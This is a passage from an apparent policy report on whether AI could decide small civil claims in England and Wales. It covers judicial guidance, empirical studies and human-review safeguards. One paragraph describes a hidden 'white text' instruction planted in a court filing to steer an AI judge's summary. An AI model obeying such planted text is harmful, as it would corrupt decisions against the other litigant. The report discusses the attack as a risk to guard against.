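Sharp also warned that Big Tech could compromise judicial independence if the courts came to depend on a small number of AI systems, according to Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*. She feared a gradual drift rather than a "dramatic coup by machine". Standard prompts and summaries would lead to standard risk scores and eventually standard outcomes, until the courts were formally independent but relied on technology that they could not inspect or control.

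She also argued that if officials buy and evaluate AI mainly to make courts more efficient, the judges' constitutional role may come second to management targets. Jones (2026) reports in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that Holli Sargeant, a Cambridge academic, found that the justice system already measures AI by its efficiency and not by whether it helps people with their legal problems.

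Vos accepted in Sydney that the dominance of American models raises "very distinct sovereignty issues", but thought there was no turning back from using them. Neither judge discussed the obvious remedy, a system that the courts own or run themselves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, make this more realistic than it was a few years ago. The courts could keep one version fixed, test it and let outsiders examine it. They would still depend on whoever trained the model, and HMCTS's record with large computer projects is not encouraging.

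### Judges who only check

Briggs asked how judges would develop their skills, or even keep them, if their usual job became reviewing a machine's work. In November 2026, Sales said that lawyers learn by reading 50 cases to find the few that matter, and by making bad points and discovering why they are bad. If judges stop researching, analysing and writing, he said, their critical faculties "will atrophy". The courts might then require a human to check every AI judgment while removing the training that teaches people how to do so.

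His solution was to train some lawyers and judges without AI. Fewer people might work in law overall, but courts and law firms would invest much more in a small group of experts who could question the AI's output. This is sensible, but it would use up some of the savings from AI, and a firm or ministry under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to skip it.

The problem would be worst if AI took over small claims. These make up about 70% of county court trials, and many judges start out hearing disputes like the joiner's as part-time deputy district judges. A lawyer who had never decided between two honest people who remembered a conversation differently would be poorly prepared to review an AI that had decided thousands of such cases.

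## What is known about AI's reliability as a judge and public acceptance of it

Vos's prediction depends on the claims that AI will decide routine cases as reliably as judges and that people will accept its decisions. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, mostly outside the UK and with invented cases.

### The same case for judges and AI

In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. Law students who had done the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model act more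 like a judge, without success. Only about eight judges read each of the four versions of the case, so the evidence on how judges decide is limited.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, law professor Eric Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

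The experiment is good evidence that AI can apply a clear rule reliably, which matters in a court that applies the same few rules thousands of times. It is weaker evidence where the law sets a loose standard, such as what is reasonable, because it counted any departure from the law as an error. A judge who reaches an unusual answer under a loose standard may just be using the discretion it gives.

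Posner does not think that stricter rule-following makes a better judge. He said that students also follow rules strictly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that AI learns from the official reasons in published judgments, which leave out much of what influences judges. A precedent may also be out of date or fit the facts badly, and an experienced judge may notice this when a strict rule-follower would not.

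That does not show the judges were right to favour a likeable defendant. In a £4,200 claim, a model that ignored the café owner's charm would do better than a judge swayed by it. But in a possession claim, a model that dismissed the tenant's illness or lost job as a plea for sympathy could get the law wrong, because those facts bear on whether eviction is reasonable.

### Closer to the average

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared models with judges on criminal sentences. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did, and they concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

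The result is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Suppose five judges would award an injured driver £2,500, £2,700, £3,000, £3,200 and £3,400. Their awards differ from the average of £2,960 by about £290 on average. An AI that awarded £3,100 would differ by only £140, so it would do better than the typical judge on this test even if it had understood the medical report no better. If all five judges undervalued knee injuries, the AI would probably undervalue them too.

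### Convincing reasons

AI models can also write judgments that look better than they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how models failed the judgment-writing part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The human examiners found "cardinal errors" in legal logic and procedure, and one warned that a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models are now at least a year old, so their failure is a poor guide to current ones, but the errors that remain in better models' judgments may be harder to spot.

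*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared the quality of models' reasoning with the accuracy of their predictions in European Court of Human Rights cases. Three people scored how comprehensive the reasoning was. Across 60 answers, their scores had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the prediction was correct. This may be partly because the scorers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, and scores that unreliable could hide a real link.

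Three AI models also scored the reasoning. They agreed with one another (0.41) much more than the people did, but only weakly with the people's average. This is a problem for any plan to have one AI check another's judgments, because two systems may agree for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

### UK cases

The closest test to an English civil claim used employment tribunal cases. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) collected tribunal decisions from 2011 to 2023 and used GPT-4 to extract the facts and claims. They then asked models and two doctoral students in employment law to predict whether the outcome of each of 1,371 cases was that the claimant won, lost or partly won, or "other".

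| Predictor | Correct, all cases | Correct, cases the students found hard |
|---|---|---|
| The two students, on average | 69% | 48% |
| T5, an older model trained on about 12,000 of the cases | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4, without examples | 54.5% | not reported |
| Answering "claimant loses" every time | 45% | not reported |

GPT-4 scored less than ten points higher than a program that always predicted defeat. Xie and colleagues described their results as a baseline for others to improve on, and current models would probably do better. The two students agreed only moderately, so part of the difficulty lies in the cases themselves.

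A higher score would still not show that AI could decide these claims. The facts came from decisions that judges wrote after they had decided whom to believe, and the wording may have hinted at the result. In the joiner's case, such a summary might record that the two parties agreed on oak shelves, when that was what they disputed. The summaries also averaged only 88 words of facts.

A second UK test measured legal knowledge. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a tool that answers questions on the insolvency law of England and Wales. GPT-4 alone scored 21%. It scored 47% when the tool's developers gave it relevant legal sources, and their best version, which used the newer GPT-4o, scored 55%. The scores are out of date, but they suggest that an AI judge's accuracy may depend heavily on the legal material the court supplies.

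Nobody appears to have published a test of AI on real County Court files, including those of litigants in person. A file in the joiner's claim might contain a defence that mostly complains about the joiner's manners, three photographs of one shelf and screenshots of half a conversation. People without lawyers often do not know which facts matter. Jones reports an analysis of more than 3,800 queries to a legal tool that used GPT-4, in which 70% of the queries contained no facts about the person's situation. A district judge can ask questions to get the missing facts. An AI could too, but the models in these experiments worked from a prepared text, so the results do not show how well one would do it.

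### Is an AI judge fair?

In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked a nationally representative sample of 1,710 Americans to rate a procedure's fairness for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Each read one story in which a man sought bail, a lighter sentence for manslaughter or a refund on a $2,500 camera, and lost. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent.

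On average, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second experiment in March 2021, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

Hearings and understandable decisions each raised the rating by about 0.3 points, and helped the algorithm about as much as the human. In the second experiment, the two improvements together raised it by 0.58 points, the same as the human's advantage. Chen and colleagues concluded that a court could offset people's preference for human judges by offering a better procedure. In their stories, the algorithm's hearing consisted of John speaking to a computer, which transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

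The offset works only if the human procedure is poor. The joiner already has the right to a hearing before a district judge, who normally explains the decision. If an AI decided the claim from the papers instead, the joiner would lose both the human judge and the hearing, a drop of almost 0.9 points based on the second experiment's figures.

Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than their beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the decision-maker understood him. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that good evidence of accuracy could persuade people. Such evidence would help Vos's case more than an appeal to younger people's habits.

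However, the participants read about somebody else's case, and the stories did not present the algorithm as quicker or cheaper. Testing Vos's prediction would require offering people a real choice between a quick machine and a slow judge, ideally in their own disputes.

Other studies give mixed results. Sargeant describes a US survey of 1,800 people, who rated judges working without AI most favourably and judges relying entirely on AI much lower. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2024 US study that also found a general aversion to AI decisions, though people from racial and ethnic minorities were more approving. In a German experiment, members of the public became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after learning how unequal human sentences were. Judges already knew this, so their views did not change. In a nationally representative survey of 2,246 Kenyans, whether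 the judge's legal analysis came from a human clerk or an AI made no significant difference to a decision's legitimacy.

If people compare AI with the courts they know, longer delays in the County Court could make an AI judge more acceptable even if the AI did not improve.

### What people in the UK think

The strongest UK evidence concerns AI that assists a judge. *The Hidden Cost of Quick Wins* (2025), by Joe Tomlinson and colleagues, describes two experiments in which people read about an appeal in the tribunal chamber that handles disputes such as those over benefits. The samples, of 1,186 and 1,242 people, matched the UK population on set characteristics. Some respondents read about the ordinary process, and others about one in which AI summarised the case papers or, in the second experiment, recorded and summarised the hearing. Sargeant gives the shares who agreed with two statements.

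| What the AI did | Statement | Ordinary process | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised the case papers | The process let the judge make an informed decision (strongly agreed) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Summarised the case papers | The process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Recorded and summarised the hearing | The process let the judge make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |
| Recorded and summarised the hearing | The process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |

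The ordinary process received very different fairness ratings in the two experiments, so comparing the columns is safer than comparing the rows. AI made the ratings worse every time. Many respondents saw it as a shortcut unsuited to a judge's role, and some thought the government might use it to manipulate results.

The result is awkward for the judiciary, which presents summaries as the uncontroversial use of AI, and for Vos, who expects people to accept much more than that. But respondents usually picture a tribunal judge who has read everything, and they might answer differently if they knew how little time a judge has to read a long bundle of papers.

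None of the UK attitude studies that Sargeant describes asked people about an AI that decides a civil claim alone. The nearest are studies of legal advice. In one, 288 participants were more willing to act on advice from an AI than from a lawyer when they did not know which was which, but there was no significant difference when they knew. The researchers noted that the AI's advice often sounded more confident. A small US study found that people's trust in an AI legal tool rose after they used it, even though it had invented cases and referred them to the wrong places. Public acceptance of an AI judge would therefore be weak evidence that it decided cases well.

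### Do the stakes matter?

Briggs guesses that people will accept a robot judge for a second-hand kettle but not for their home. Chen and colleagues similarly expected people to mind an algorithm less in the refund dispute than in sentencing. The gap between human and algorithm, calculated from their figures, was about 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. The order fits Briggs's guess, but the differences between the gaps were not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a considerable effect, and none of its stories involved losing a home.

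The kind of case affected the ratings more than whether a human or AI decided it. When a human decided both, people rated the refund procedure more than a point lower than sentencing. They may have disliked that the retailer's terms forced the customer into arbitration. If so, starting with small claims would not guarantee that people readily accept AI decisions.

A UK survey of 105 people found no simple pattern either. According to Sargeant, 58% said they were likely to use a chatbot for advice about a tenancy, 39% about a divorce and 25% about a civil dispute, although a tenancy problem can cost someone their home and many civil disputes are about modest sums. The sample is small, and people may feel differently about being judged by AI than about asking its advice, so the survey is only a hint that Briggs's line may be in the wrong place.

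### What the justice system measures

Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or development in administrative, civil and family justice. Jones reported that only seven had any public evaluation data. She found no study of what happened to people in a UK justice setting whose cases AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluations mostly relied on staff's estimates of the time they had saved and their satisfaction with the output.

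One of the better evaluations, a Home Office test of a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims, did not report on applicants' experience. It also had too few cases to check whether errors in the summaries fell more heavily on particular nationalities or languages. Specialists removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete before officials used them. With those removed, decisions were similar in quality to those of a group working without the tool.

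Sargeant accepts that a faster system itself improves access to justice. She said in *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, that her report "is not an argument against AI in justice". But her findings mean that the courts could use AI for several more years without learning whether Vos is right. Data on time savings would not answer that question, because they would show only that AI is cheap, which few people doubt.

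### What a trial would have to measure

HMCTS could begin by having an AI decide small claims that judges are also deciding, without showing the AI's decisions to the judges or the parties. HMCTS would need to handle the parties' data lawfully, but only the judge's decision would count, so the exercise should not require the legislation that Vos thinks AI judges need.

The trial would need a standard for reliability, which Vos has not given. To set one, several district judges could separately decide the same claims from the files and the hearing recordings. If two judges picked the same winner in 80% of claims, an AI that agreed with each of them in 80% of claims would be as reliable as they are by that measure. The court should also compare the sums awarded. It should have senior judges examine the disagreements without knowing which decisions came from the AI, because the agreement rate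 alone would treat an AI's correction of a judge's mistake as an error.

With 400 claims, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. But only 17% of defended claims have no lawyer on either side. That would be 68 of the 400, and the margin for those would be more than nine points. The trial would need to include extra claims of this kind, because an AI is most likely to go wrong on them.

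Courts should test whether an AI judge favours the better-written argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for this, in which 20 set-ups of different models decided identical prompts so that researchers could measure how far advocates' arguments swayed them. A court could give the AI a litigant's own account and then a lawyer's version of the same facts. If the result changed, the AI would favour whoever could afford a lawyer or a better chatbot. Human judges may also be swayed by better writing, so they should take the same test.

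Bias would be harder to measure. Sargeant describes a study of 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions in which different statistical methods gave conflicting results on unfairness, because none could separate bias from legitimate differences between cases. Rerunning a claim with only the names swapped avoids part of that problem, since the correct answer should stay the same.

Only a live trial could show whether people accept the decisions, and that would need an Act of Parliament and the parties' consent. People who volunteered would differ from those who refused, so the court would have to assign the volunteers' claims at random to the AI or a judge. It could then follow both groups for a year and record how long each case took, including any appeal, whether the loser paid without bailiffs, and whether both sides understood the reasons and felt that someone had considered their case. It should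 also ask people who did not appeal why they didn't.

If a court surveyed people whose cases had been decided by AI, it would have to report the losing parties' answers separately. Claimants using the online money claims service were far more satisfied than defendants, and a single average could hide a large group who thought the AI had treated them unfairly.

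## What judges may do with AI now

The judiciary has set most of the limits on how judges in England and Wales may use AI. The senior judiciary issued guidance in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss added a position statement that rules out machine-made decisions. Neither document is legislation or a rule of court, so the judiciary can change both without Parliament's approval.

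### The guidance of 2023 to 2025

The first version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023), came out a year after ChatGPT. It allowed judges and their staff to use AI to summarise long texts, plan presentations and write emails. It advised against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots did not "produce convincing analysis or reasoning". It also advised against using AI for legal research, except to remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. Judges had to check anything an AI gave them before relying on it and keep private information out of AI tools.

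All three versions make judges "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name", so a judge who cites an invented case cannot blame the software. Birss explained the principle to expert witnesses in June 2025 by comparing AI with a Google search. According to *Seven key insights* (Lee, 2025), he called AI handy for recalling something you had forgotten, but unsafe for answering a question when you could not recognise the right answer.

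Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so the joiner might never learn that the district judge had used an AI summary of the café owner's defence. Briggs has called for complete transparency about AI, under which judges would have to disclose much more.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued the second version of the guidance on 14 April 2025. The main change was that judges now had a private AI tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on their work devices. Anything they typed into it while signed in to their judicial account would stay secure, which made it practical to use AI on real case papers. The advice on research and analysis did not change.

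The current version, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued in October 2025, adds the instruction that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." A summary can show the judge what to look for in the owner's defence, but it can no longer replace reading it. This is realistic for a small claim but harder in a large commercial case. Birss said in June that people were close to being unable to cope unaided with the volume of documents in civil litigation.

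The October version also warns about "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see. The café owner could hide a line in his defence telling any AI to describe the joiner's work as dangerous. A judge who read both the defence and the AI's summary would notice that they did not match, but an AI deciding the claim alone might follow the instruction.

The sentence on legal analysis describes "current" chatbots but has not changed since 2023. The models have improved greatly since then, so it is now badly out of date. The rule on personal responsibility is less dated because it does not depend on how good the AI is.

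The guidance sets no penalty for judges who ignore it. A litigant who found out that a judge had relied on an unchecked summary would normally have to appeal on the ordinary grounds.

### What the government has planned

The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice*, published on 31 July 2025, covers prisons and probation as well as courts and tribunals. Its priorities are better governance and infrastructure, AI tools for particular services, and investment in staff and outside partners. The plan's web page describes a three-year programme with the motto "Scan, Pilot, Scale".

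The law firm Peters & Peters (2025) says the plan uses AI to support human decisions, not replace them, and regards the plan's commitment to judicial independence as central. This reflects both ministers' caution and the limits of their power, since they can buy software for the courts but cannot tell a judge how to decide a case.

In June 2026 the courts service, HMCTS, published its own AI Adoption Plan. HMCTS's *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) says AI may in future "assist with certain aspects of judicial decision-making" but will not replace judges in "final determinations". An HMCTS (2026) infographic shows more modest uses being explored: transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation.

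The phrase "final determinations" leaves a gap. It does not cover extending a deadline by a few days, which Vos gave in 2022 as his example of a decision that a machine could make first. The judiciary's position statement closed the gap four months later.

### A tax decision prepared with AI

Judge Christopher McNall has given the clearest public account of using AI under the guidance. He sits in the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against decisions of the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). His decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, released on 22 August 2025, concerned eleven appeals over offshore trusts, with about £15 million of tax at stake. He had to decide only which documents HMRC must hand over before the main hearing, not who owed the tax.

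The taxpayers had asked for five categories of document. McNall ordered HMRC to search again for two and to disclose a narrowed version of two more. He refused the last, which covered HMRC's internal papers and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

He used AI mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked that they were accurate and did no legal research with the tool. He thought the application suited AI because both sides had put their whole case in writing and agreed to do without a hearing. There were no witnesses, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. By that reasoning, the joiner's claim would be poorly suited to AI, because the two sides remember their agreement differently.

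McNall wrote that it was the first decision in which he had "grasped the nettle" of using AI. He did not have to disclose his use of it, but thought it appropriate to explain what he had done. He relied partly on a 2024 practice direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals encouraged judges to use any available tools to produce decisions quickly. He also wrote that the April guidance had mandated Copilot Chat, when it had only made the tool available.

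The decision illustrates what checking a summary involves. McNall doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. A summary could have left this out and still read well, and only someone who knew the taxpayers' submissions would have noticed the omission.

McNall insisted that the judgment in the decision was "entirely mine", and cited *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, in which the Upper Tribunal held that a fair reading of a decision must make clear that the judge brought independent judgment to it. That was a reasonable test when only people could write decisions. An AI can now write one that gives the same impression, so readers have to rely on the judge to be honest about who did the reasoning. McNall's disclosure is therefore useful, but the guidance lets each judge decide whether to make one.

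### The position statement of October 2026

Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued its position statement on 9 October 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary describes the statement as a guide for senior judges working with HMCTS and the ministry on adopting AI, whereas the guidance is for individual judges. In the statement, the judiciary promises a "cautious but positive" approach with strict safeguards and robust testing.

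It goes further than the guidance in setting out what AI may not do. AI must not determine the outcome of a case. It also must not displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, as Scottish Legal News reported. Extending a deadline involves discretion, so AI may not make even Vos's "very minor decisions". In the whiplash claim, software could still look up the £965 tariff sum, but a judge would have to choose the £500 deduction.

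According to Rose, the statement also requires the judge in charge of a case to review, verify and approve anything an AI produces for the case, and holds that judge fully accountable for the result. This is stricter than a general duty to check for accuracy because it covers each output, but such checks may not work in practice.

The table shows how the statement and the guidance apply to the joiner's £4,200 claim if the judiciary has approved the tool for the task.

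| What the district judge might ask the AI to do | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put the text messages in date order | Yes | The judge can check the result against the messages |
| Summarise the café owner's defence | Yes | The judge must read the defence too |
| Recall a familiar rule about faulty work | Yes, with care | The judge would recognise the rule, but should check it in an authoritative source |
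| Find law that the judge does not know | Advised against | The judge could not tell whether the answer was right |
| Suggest how much to take off the price | Unclear, probably not | The judge would still decide, but the figure could displace the judge's reasoning |
| Decide whose account to believe | No | This is assessing evidence |
| Fix the sum that the owner must pay | No | This determines the outcome |
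| Check the finished judgment for contradictions | Yes | The judge has already decided, and Birss does this himself |

The suggested price is the hardest case. A judge who worked out a figure before comparing it with the AI's would probably comply. A judge who saw the AI's figure first and found no reason to change it would have approved it, but might not have done much reasoning.

The judiciary has tested AI for transcription, summaries, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work. The pilots also examined how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reported error rates.

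Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK, protect it to the standard that large organisations expect and have no access to the web. The lack of web access reduces the risk of leaks and of the AI picking up unreliable material online. It also means an approved tool cannot use recent cases unless someone supplies them, which fits the advice against using AI for research.

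A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, assesses the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can go ahead. The ministry has a separate AI steering group, which Computer Weekly described as bringing together the ministry's senior leaders. HMCTS would probably need the judge-led group's agreement to test an AI on small claims without showing its answers to the judges. The statement does not seem to forbid such a test, because the AI's answers would not affect any case.

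### Do Birss and Vos disagree?

Vos predicted in August 2026 that AI would inevitably become the decision-maker in some fields. Seven weeks later, Birss issued a statement forbidding AI decision-making. The two positions are mostly compatible, because Birss set out what judges may do now, while Vos was predicting what a future Parliament might allow.

Vos supported the present limits. He issued the October 2025 guidance jointly with Birss, the Lady Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals, according to the notice that announced it, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Birss has said that he would not bet against AI one day becoming a better decision-maker than a judge. About a week before they issued the guidance, he told a conference of legal regulators that AI making decisions in place of judges would need "some proper legislative basis",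 according to Rose. Vos had been saying for months that this would need a basis in legislation.

At the same conference, Birss agreed that people can't trust AI but disagreed that they should therefore avoid it. He thinks people can safely use a tool they distrust, as long as they never forget that they distrust it. For example, he considers it safe to have AI summarise a text the user already knows.

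Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) describes how Birss follows this approach. After finishing a judgment, he uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies. The chatbot is not always right, but it often finds a passage he can make clearer. A clerk could do the same check, but the chatbot takes seconds. "It's not judging the case, but it is helping me," he said. He did not know of any judge who used AI to write whole judgments.

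This way of working cannot extend to machine-made decisions. Birss can ignore a bad suggestion because he knows what he meant to write, but nobody knows the right answer to the joiner's claim before someone decides it. The parties would have to trust the AI, and would need strong evidence to do so. Vos expects AI to become reliable enough for routine cases. Birss has treated that as a possibility without predicting it.

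They also differ in how much they say about economic pressure. In Edinburgh, Vos pointed out that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already use AI extensively to inform their decisions. He warned that countries with very large caseloads might adopt machine-made decisions without properly considering whether they suited the type of case. England and Wales could come under similar pressure if the number of defended claims keeps rising. The judiciary has promised to keep reviewing its approach as the technology develops, so it could relax the limits by approving one more kind of "support" at a time.

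### Litigants in person and the five-page limit

Birss is more immediately concerned with the AI that litigants use. He told the regulators that a real lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but that many people who use chatbots would never see a lawyer. Judges often found that these people now explained their cases more clearly and made more relevant points. At the event Law360 covered, he said judges "can't just tell people they can't use these tools".

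AI can also produce far too much text. One litigant in person filed a 300-page skeleton argument, which is normally a short outline of a party's case. Mr Justice Mellor, a High Court judge, described a 700-page witness statement that he thought Craig Wright had clearly drafted with AI. Wright, who falsely claimed to have invented bitcoin, then filed 900 pages of grounds of appeal with many invented cases.

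Birss proposed that litigants in person should have perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they wanted. The Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already limit pages, and he saw no reason why lower courts should not. "I think there's something to be done there, and I propose to do it," he said.

At two minutes a page, a judge would need ten hours to read 300 pages and ten minutes to read five. The joiner could easily describe a dispute about shelves in five pages, and a chatbot can shorten a document as easily as it can lengthen one. The limit's weakness is that a litigant could move the rest of the argument into an exhibit, which the judge would still have to read. The limit would work better if the court could ignore any argument in the exhibits. Birss would also need the Civil Procedure Rule Committee to write the rule and a minister to approve it.

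He agrees with the Civil Justice Council that lawyers need not disclose using AI for most court documents if a lawyer takes professional responsibility for them, though the council is working towards more openness about AI in expert evidence. Litigants in person have no professional regulator. Under the guidance, a judge who suspects that one of them has used a chatbot should ask what checks they made and tell them that they are responsible for what they file. Birss also worries that fluent AI-written documents could hide a litigant's lack of mental capacity to conduct a case.

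Birss became Master of the Rolls on 1 November 2026 and is still the lead judge for AI, according to Scottish Legal News' *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*. He therefore heads civil justice and chairs the group that decides which AI tools judges may use. He was due to lecture on AI and legal reasoning at the University of Glasgow on 20 November, but the text does not appear to be public yet.

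## The forms of human review proposed, and whether they would work

For now, judges are the human check on AI in the courts, and the October 2026 statement makes them responsible for every outcome. If Parliament let an AI decide claims, other safeguards would have to provide part of that check. Judges have discussed five: the parties' consent, a list of decisions that only humans may make, a person's approval of each decision, disclosure of what the AI did, and an appeal to a human judge.

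### Consent

Vos would allow machine-made decisions only after legislation and with the parties' fully informed consent. In the joiner's claim, the natural time to ask for consent would be after mediation had failed, when both sides would know what they were arguing about. To give informed consent, they would also need to know how long they would wait for a judge, how often the AI disagreed with judges in similar claims, and whether they could appeal.

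Consent given before any dispute is worth much less. Vos told an arbitration audience in June 2026 that widespread "AI Arbitration clauses" were not far-fetched, and such a clause could go unread for years. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, a term that commits a consumer to arbitration is already automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000. That rule would not help the joiner or the café owner, who both made the contract in the course of business. An Act on AI decisions could go further by invalidating any consent that a party to a small claim gave before the dispute arose.

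Whether people freely consent to an AI decision when the alternative is a year's wait for a judge depends partly on who controls the wait. People often accept low settlements to avoid delay, and those settlements are still considered valid. But when the courts offer a choice between a quick AI decision and a long wait for a judge, the government decides how many judges there are and saves money whenever someone gives up waiting for one. The choice is also much less free for someone who needs the money for next month's rent than for a business that can wait. Parliament could reduce the pressure by setting a maximum wait for a judge and suspending the AI option in any court that exceeded it.

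Requiring both sides to consent would also limit how much work the AI took over. If, hypothetically, 60% of claimants and 40% of defendants would accept an AI, and their choices were unrelated, both sides would agree in only 24% of claims.

### Decisions reserved for humans

In the Blackstone Lecture, Vos considered extending the data protection right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". He rejected the idea because a person could still approve a long list of machine-prepared decisions. He credited the point to a French administrative judge, who had told a conference that this made European rules easy to get round. Vos instead suggested a fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence.

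The word "material" matters most because it would rule out a mere signature. Vos did not define it, and he recognised that "empathy" would be harder still to define, because even an arithmetical award can upset the person who receives it. He also expected technology companies and governments to resist any limit on automation that depended on whether a decision involved some empathy.

A court could reserve certain types of case for human judges, which is an easy rule to apply. For example, judges could decide all possession claims and the AI all claims for money. But suppose a landlord sues a tenant only for £2,900 in rent, the AI finds that the tenant owes it, and the landlord then brings a possession claim based on the same arrears. A human judge would consider whether eviction was reasonable, but the tenant would not normally be allowed to dispute the debt again, so the AI would have settled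 the main fact against the tenant.

Reserving cases for humans according to what is at stake would avoid this, and Briggs's list of liberty, home, children and financial ruin could serve as the test. But someone would have to find out whether losing each claim would ruin the defendant, and many defendants send the court no information. If software sorted the cases, it would determine who was entitled to a human decision-maker.

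Another choice is between giving people a right to a human decision and banning machine decisions. Vos has accepted that some people may prefer a machine even in a custody dispute. A right would let them choose one if the other parent agreed. A ban would protect people from being pressed into giving up the right, but it would also override the few who sincerely wanted a machine to decide.

### Approval by a human: the AI arbitrator

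In the United States, parties can already use a system in which an AI drafts the decision and a person approves it. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers arbitrations, and its international arm launched this "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided from documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the association had trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The system now takes other commercial cases too.

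The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, describe the process:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has 10 working days to agree, and the association refunds the fee if it refuses.
2. The parties file their arguments and evidence in turn, with 10 working days for each step.
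3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and law, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
4. The AI sets out the key issues, which a human arbitrator can edit, and then analyses them, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it and signs it.

This is better than asking a person to review a finished judgment. The parties can catch a misreading of their own case, which they are well placed to do, and the arbitrator can redirect the AI before it reaches a result. But the parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the award or barely changed it. They also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in any later court case.

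Two other rules weaken the check. The AI selects the arbitrator who will review its work, although either party can object to the choice for bias. The arbitrator must issue the award within five working days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Once the award is issued, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. The association's website advertises "100% Human Judgment", but under its rules both parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision".

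There is little evidence yet of how well it works. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not issued a single award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association now cites "early results" of cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Quinn Emanuel's article, which reported no awards, gave almost the same figures as the association's claims, so they may have begun as estimates. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a larger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45. If both sides used all the time the rules allow, a case would take at least nine weeks, so the shorter times depend on the parties filing early. None of these figures shows whether the awards were right.

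Vos saw no reason in principle why competent commercial parties should not agree to this, and expected its popularity to become clear soon. In England, the loser could try to challenge such an award under the Arbitration Act by arguing that the way it was obtained was contrary to public policy. Vos regarded that as a theoretical possibility and did not predict that it would succeed.

The $2,500 fee is enough to pay for a substantive human review. If the arbitrator received $1,500 of it and charged $400 an hour, it would cover nearly four hours' work. But the fee is well over a third of the joiner's claim. A builder owed $50,000 can afford human approval of this quality, while a County Court could offer it in small claims only if taxpayers paid.

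### A judge with 1,000 decisions

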